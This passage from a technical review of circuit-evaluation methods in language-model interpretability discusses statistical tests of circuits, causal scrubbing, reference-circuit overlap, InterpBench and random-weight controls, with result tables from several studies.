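None of these scores has a standard threshold for being too large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis and a significance level of 0.05. In the table, "score" means performance on the task, such as the logit difference for IOI.

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
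|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the full model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | do not reject it |
| Independence | The score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the full model's score | do not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge would, over 90% of the time | do not reject it for any edge |
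| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | reject it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | reject it |

The minimality test looks for useless edges in a circuit, but it needs examples of such edges for comparison. Shi and colleagues create them by adding a random path from input to output, which they assume contributes nothing. They then remove one of the new edges, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 to 10,000 times to see how much the score changes by chance.

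They applied the first three tests, which they call idealised, to six circuits. Two came from models compiled with Tracr. Another, the induction circuit, continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
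| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI circuit fails this minimality test, although every head passed Wang and colleagues' version. A head can be necessary even when some of its edges are not. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. The Python documentation circuit passes even though a few of its edges are unnecessary. The useless edges it was compared with had effects of almost exactly zero, so even a tiny effect counted as significant.

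A failed equivalence test isn't always serious, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the margin. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. The independence test has a similar weakness. If the model without the circuit scored exactly 4 on every prompt, its score would be independent of the full model's, yet it could still do the task. A pass on either test is also weak evidence if there are few prompts, since tests on small samples rarely reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

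The other two tests are easier to pass. Of the four non-Tracr circuits, IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python documentation circuit failed this ablation test.

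In the removal tests for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when activations were replaced with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. It may be because ablating only the circuit mixes clean and corrupted signals, which can push the answer further from the model's than a fully corrupted run does. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

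### Causal scrubbing

All the tests so far evaluate a set of nodes or edges, but they don't test whether a researcher is right about what those components do. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes a way to test a full explanation, including what information each part of the model carries and how the model combines it.

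According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* posts, an explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Suppose a researcher claims that a head passes on only the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. Its activation on the prompt about Mary and John should then be interchangeable with its activation on any prompt where the first occurrence is in the same position, even if the names differ. The researcher makes such swaps throughout the model and checks whether its behaviour changes. A faithfulness test would leave this head's activation alone, since the head is in the circuit.

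An experiment by Wang and colleagues uses the same logic on a smaller scale. They replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with those from prompts that had different names, positions or both:

| Position information | Name information | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 |
| original | random | 2.45 |
| reversed | original | −0.99 |
| reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

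If the S-inhibition heads passed on only a position, using random names would have left the logit difference at 3.55. It fell to 2.45, so the heads also pass on which name to avoid, although position matters more. The duplicate token and induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads, came much closer to passing on only a position. Swapping in their outputs from prompts with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. A faithfulness score for the 26 heads would be the same whichever explanation was true.

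*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the percentage of the model's loss that each explanation recovers, a graded score much like normalised faithfulness. Because the score is an average, a wrong explanation can recover the full loss if the swaps help on some prompts and hurt on others. A vague explanation can also pass. Someone who claims that every component depends on the entire prompt allows no swaps, so the behaviour can't change. A high score is therefore more impressive for an explanation that permits many swaps.

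Geiger (2025) puts causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis into one mathematical framework, causal abstraction, which formalises when a simpler causal model accurately describes a more detailed one.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

Many papers skip these tests and instead measure how much a new circuit overlaps with a reference circuit that someone found by hand. This comparison doesn't require running the circuit, but high overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with hand-found ones and were still sometimes unfaithful. Overlap counts all edges equally, so a circuit could match 99 of 100 reference edges and still fail completely because it lacks the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

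Hanna and colleagues measured how well the overlap between two circuits predicts their faithfulness on each other's tasks. They used nine tasks, including IOI, three versions of Greater-Than, and hypernymy, which means naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). For each task they chose the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks and divided its faithfulness by that of the task's own circuit.

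Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Hanna and colleagues still advise against using overlap as a predictor, because the easy cases account for much of the correlation. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits succeed. In between, overlap is a poor guide:

| Pair of tasks | Node overlap | Faithfulness on each other's task |
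|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy and naming a country from its capital | 0.58 | 0.61 one way, 0.2 the other |
| Greater-Than with prices and with number sequences | 0.64 | high both ways |

The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on naming countries, and the country circuit scored 0.2 on hypernymy. An overlap measure like the Jaccard index gives only one value per pair of circuits, so it could not predict both scores. The hypernymy circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks. It was moderately faithful even on subject–verb agreement.

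A low overlap with the reference circuit doesn't prove that the new circuit is worse. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful, but any two usually had a Jaccard index of only 0.5 to 0.7, so if one were the reference, the others would look partly wrong.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that if a hand-found circuit really is complete, overlap with it could measure completeness, which is harder to test than faithfulness. But hand-found circuits can be incomplete, as the greedy search showed for IOI. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the researchers who found these circuits ablated one component at a time, without considering interactions. Hanna and colleagues propose weighting each edge by its importance score, so that missing a crucial edge would lower the overlap score more than missing a minor one. Researchers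 would then have to publish the edge scores along with their circuits.

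## Whether the more faithful circuit is the better account of the model

A researcher with two circuits of the same size will usually keep the one with the higher faithfulness score. Researchers can't check whether this is the right choice in GPT-2 small, because they don't know for certain which parts the model uses for a task. They can check more easily in models built around a known circuit.

### How InterpBench builds a known circuit into a model

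Models compiled with Tracr are unlike trained models because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers, each to carry out a given program. Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 use programs from Tracr and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

They started from an existing method, interchange intervention training, in which a researcher assigns each step of the program to a head or an MLP layer. The researcher runs the program on one input, but gives one step the value it has on a second input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the transformer, giving the matching head or layer the activation it has on the second input, and trains the transformer to produce the program's output.

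This method never swaps the activations of components that have no assigned step, so it doesn't directly constrain what those components do. If the program computes $3x$, the assigned component could output $3x$ while two others output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. Every swap of the assigned component would give the right answer, yet ablating either of the others would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalise the transformer if its output differs from the correct one. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation input.

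Even so, as with the Tracr models, the known circuit is correct only under some ablations. Resample-ablating or mean-ablating components outside the circuit barely changed the output, but zero-ablating some of them did change it. The extra penalty stops these components from carrying information that varies between inputs, but they can still add a constant, which zero ablation removes.

### Edge recovery and faithfulness can disagree

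Once the circuit is known, researchers can measure how well a search method recovers its edges. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of the circuit's edges included against the share of other edges included as the cutoff moves down the method's ranking of edges. The area is the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

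On the 16 main InterpBench models, ACDC recovered edges clearly better than Subnetwork Probing over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equally good on hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, but plain EAP, which depends on a single gradient, did poorly. They noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the models were trained to 100%.

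The model with a known IOI circuit that Mueller and colleagues trained for MIB makes it possible to set edge recovery beside faithfulness for the same methods:

| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending token vectors | 0.71 | 0.03 |
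| EAP-IG, blending later activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching has the best CMD in the table but the worst edge recovery. The information flow routes method recovers edges as well as the usual version of EAP-IG, but its circuits are far less faithful.

The two columns come from different models, so they don't show that one circuit can be both faithful and wrong. Exact patching also did badly on CMD in Qwen-2.5, so its success in GPT-2 small may be the exception. The small number of prompts it ran on can't fully explain its poor edge recovery, because noise would push AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that. Small gaps in AUROC don't mean much either, since a random ranking scored 0.44. The table is still a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method finds the right edges.

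### Comparing circuits of equal size

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the choice between two circuits on fourteen tasks. Ten came from InterpBench. The other four used pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than and completing an acronym in GPT-2 small, and completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. Each task has a reference circuit, from 8 attention heads for acronyms to 963 edges for IOI, and they compared only circuits of the same size as the reference.

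Each circuit $S$ gets two scores:

- $F(S)$ is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured as the KL divergence from the full model with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The ablation can be resample, mean or zero.
- $Q(S)$ is the share of answers on 100 test prompts that match the full model's, always under resample ablation. For Greater-Than, it is the share of answers with a later year.

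If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Pairs with tied scores stay in the total but never count as misranked.

They first made edited copies of each reference circuit, without using a search method, by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with random ones from outside the circuit. $Q$ reflected the damage, as one would hope. The IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of answers, but its copies averaged 95% with 5% of the edges replaced and 48% with 75% replaced.

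With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of edited copies on the pretrained-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Other ablations could be much worse. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when one of the two circuits was the IOI reference, misranking 3.9% of pairs compared with 33.9%.

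### Choosing among the outputs of a search

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (Subnetwork Probing with masks on edges) 30 times each on every task. All 1,680 resulting circuits had the size of the reference. On the pretrained-model tasks, faithfulness misranked these shares of the pairs found by the same method:

| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
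| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

About 15% of the pairs were tied on $Q$, so tossing a coin would misrank around 42%. Faithfulness under resample ablation misranks far fewer, 18.0% over all four methods. Faithfulness under zero ablation misranks 41.2%, so it is almost useless for predicting which of two similar circuits will agree more often with the model under resample ablation.

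Misranking was less common on InterpBench (8.7% with resample ablation), but 38% of those pairs were tied. Without the ties, the rates are about 21% for the pretrained models and 14% for InterpBench.

Using a different measure doesn't solve the problem. With resample ablation, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pretrained-model pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%. Counting each pair once per ablation, all three measures favoured the worse circuit in 8.5% of comparisons. They come from the same circuit runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Geng and colleagues also score the circuit's logit and probability differences without comparing them to the full model's, so a circuit whose differences exceed the model's scores higher than one that matches them.

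### How much is lost by choosing the wrong circuit

Most of the losses under resample ablation are small. Among misranked pairs of edited copies on the pretrained-model tasks, the median loss in $Q$ was 1 percentage point. For the outputs of search methods it was smaller still:

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Misranked pairs | Median loss in $Q$ when misranked | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
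|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 points | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 9.5% |

For IOI, $Q$ comes from 300 answers, because each of the 100 test prompts runs with three different corrupted prompts. A loss of 0.67 points is therefore two answers. The ranking of the two circuits could easily reverse on another sample of test prompts, and Geng and colleagues count misrankings without setting a minimum gap.

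$Q$ and KL divergence can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49:

| | "Mary" | "John" | KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0008 | no |
| Circuit 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.57 | yes |

Circuit 1 reproduces the model almost perfectly, but Circuit 2 has the higher $Q$, even though it puts all its probability on one answer where the model splits its probability between answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change can flip an answer, but they still call the circuit with the higher $Q$ better.

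$Q$ also doesn't measure whether a circuit is the real mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge and their InterpBench results show. On all ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model on average at least as often as the known circuit did. On one task, EAP-IG's circuits agreed on every answer, while the known circuit agreed on 97.8%. This may be because the known circuit uses its edges less efficiently. To reproduce how InterpBench runs it, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each of its nodes, which turned one circuit of 30 edges into one of 587. A search allowed the same number of edges can limit itself to ones that help.

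### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion, the effect of replacement values on the nodes inside the circuit. Suppose a name mover is in the circuit but the head that determines where it attends is not. If that head's output is replaced with its value from a prompt with the names in another order, the name mover copies the wrong name. A circuit without the name mover avoids this error and may score higher, even if the name mover is mainly responsible for the intact model's answer.

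To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search outputs and gave some of the missing inputs their normal values back:

1. Group the edges outside the circuits by the node they lead into.
2. Pick some of these groups at random and restore their activations from the full model's run on the clean prompt, wherever a circuit leaves those edges out.
3. Recompute faithfulness on the validation prompts and check whether the circuit with the higher original $Q$ now scores higher.
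4. If it does, restore the same groups on the test prompts and check again.

They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. At the 5% level, at least one selection did so for 60 pairs, and the first to do so typically restored the inputs of a single node, with a median of 17 edges.

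The experiment shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a small part of what replaces the missing edges. It is weaker evidence that restoring those inputs corrects the ranking. Each pair had up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. The researchers chose only pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, and they did not try the same restorations on pairs that were ranked correctly. If restoring inputs reversed those just as often, it would be changing rankings regardless of whether they were correct. Restored inputs can also give a circuit information it would never have computed. The researchers also did not recompute $Q$ after the restoration, so the circuit that was better before may no longer be better afterwards.

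$Q$, the standard that decides which circuit is better, also comes from a circuit run with resample ablation, so the same distortion affects it. In the 50 pairs misranked under resample ablation, the disagreement between $F$ and $Q$ must therefore also involve something else, such as the different measures or prompts.

With mean and zero ablation, $F$ and $Q$ use different replacements, and scores under different replacements often disagree. The disagreement is clearest in InterpBench, for pairs made up of the known circuit and an edited copy. Faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 2.8% of these pairs and never lost as much as 5 points of $Q$, while zero ablation misranked 30.5%, with a median loss of about 7 points. One would expect this in models where components outside the circuit may add constants.

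Researchers can usually use faithfulness under resample ablation to tell a badly damaged circuit from a good one, but it is unreliable for choosing between two good ones. They should treat a small difference in faithfulness as a tie, also report each circuit's agreement with the model's answers, and check whether the same circuit still scores higher under a second type of ablation.

### Several circuits can be equally faithful

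Even with a perfect measure, several circuits could tie for the best score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer on every validation input.

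They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, by assigning every neuron a gate that fits its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 such readings each, or over 45,000 in total. The median number of readings per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Some of the circuits may differ only by an edge that has no effect, and a circuit counts as perfect if its final answer is right, even if its output is a little off. Some explanations differ only in their labels. In another XOR network, the researchers counted "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" as separate algorithms, although both use the same two neurons and differ only in what counts as 0 and 1.

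It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why.

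Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with another OR gate. The gate's two input nodes, $A$ and $B$, copy the same value, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output differs from the model's when the nodes missing from the circuit are set to 0. In the last two columns, the researcher also forces one node to 1 in the model, and in the circuit if it contains that node.

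| Circuit | Normal run | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 0 | 0 | $1-p$ |
| $B$ only | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | $p$ | 1 | 1 |

On a normal run, three circuits match the model perfectly. Two of them are equally small, and since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, no rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between these circuits. Forcing a node to 1 separates the three, because only the circuit with both nodes then matches the model every time. Adding interventions can only rule out circuits that were perfect before. We knew which nodes to force in this example, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a language model with backups that work on only some prompts.

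*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit equally well, or at least saying that others exist. Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. In the example, either node alone predicts the output, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to know about both.

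### Comparing with random and untrained models

The dead salmon of the title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability needs similar controls, and proposes running the whole analysis on models that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real model and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th of $N$ random copies, then

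$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{N+1}$$

is the p-value for the claim that the real model's score is higher than one would get from random weights. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single copy that matches the real model is enough to make the result non-significant at the usual 5% level.

The paper's experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words themselves and can still be read after passing through random layers. Comparing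 the probes only with chance would have wrongly suggested that this information came from the trained layers.

For circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work, including exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations even in random networks. Applying the test to a language model would require choosing the score carefully. An untrained model gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the prompt, so almost any circuit would match it with a KL divergence close to 0, and circuits from the untrained copies would probably look more faithful than those from the real model. Normalised faithfulness would be unstable, because the full and the empty circuit give almost the same result and the denominator is close to 0. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model,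 which may keep enough of the behaviour for a meaningful score.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the trained model, as MIB and Shi and colleagues do, tests whether the chosen edges do better than other edges. Running the search on an untrained model tests whether it would have produced an equally good result where there was nothing to find. Conmy and colleagues ran a similar test with scrambled models, and Subnetwork Probing partly failed it. Neither control is enough to choose between two rival circuits, since in the example with $A$ and $B$ both of the smallest circuits would beat the empty one. Choosing between them requires testing one against the other, with an intervention on which they make different predictions.
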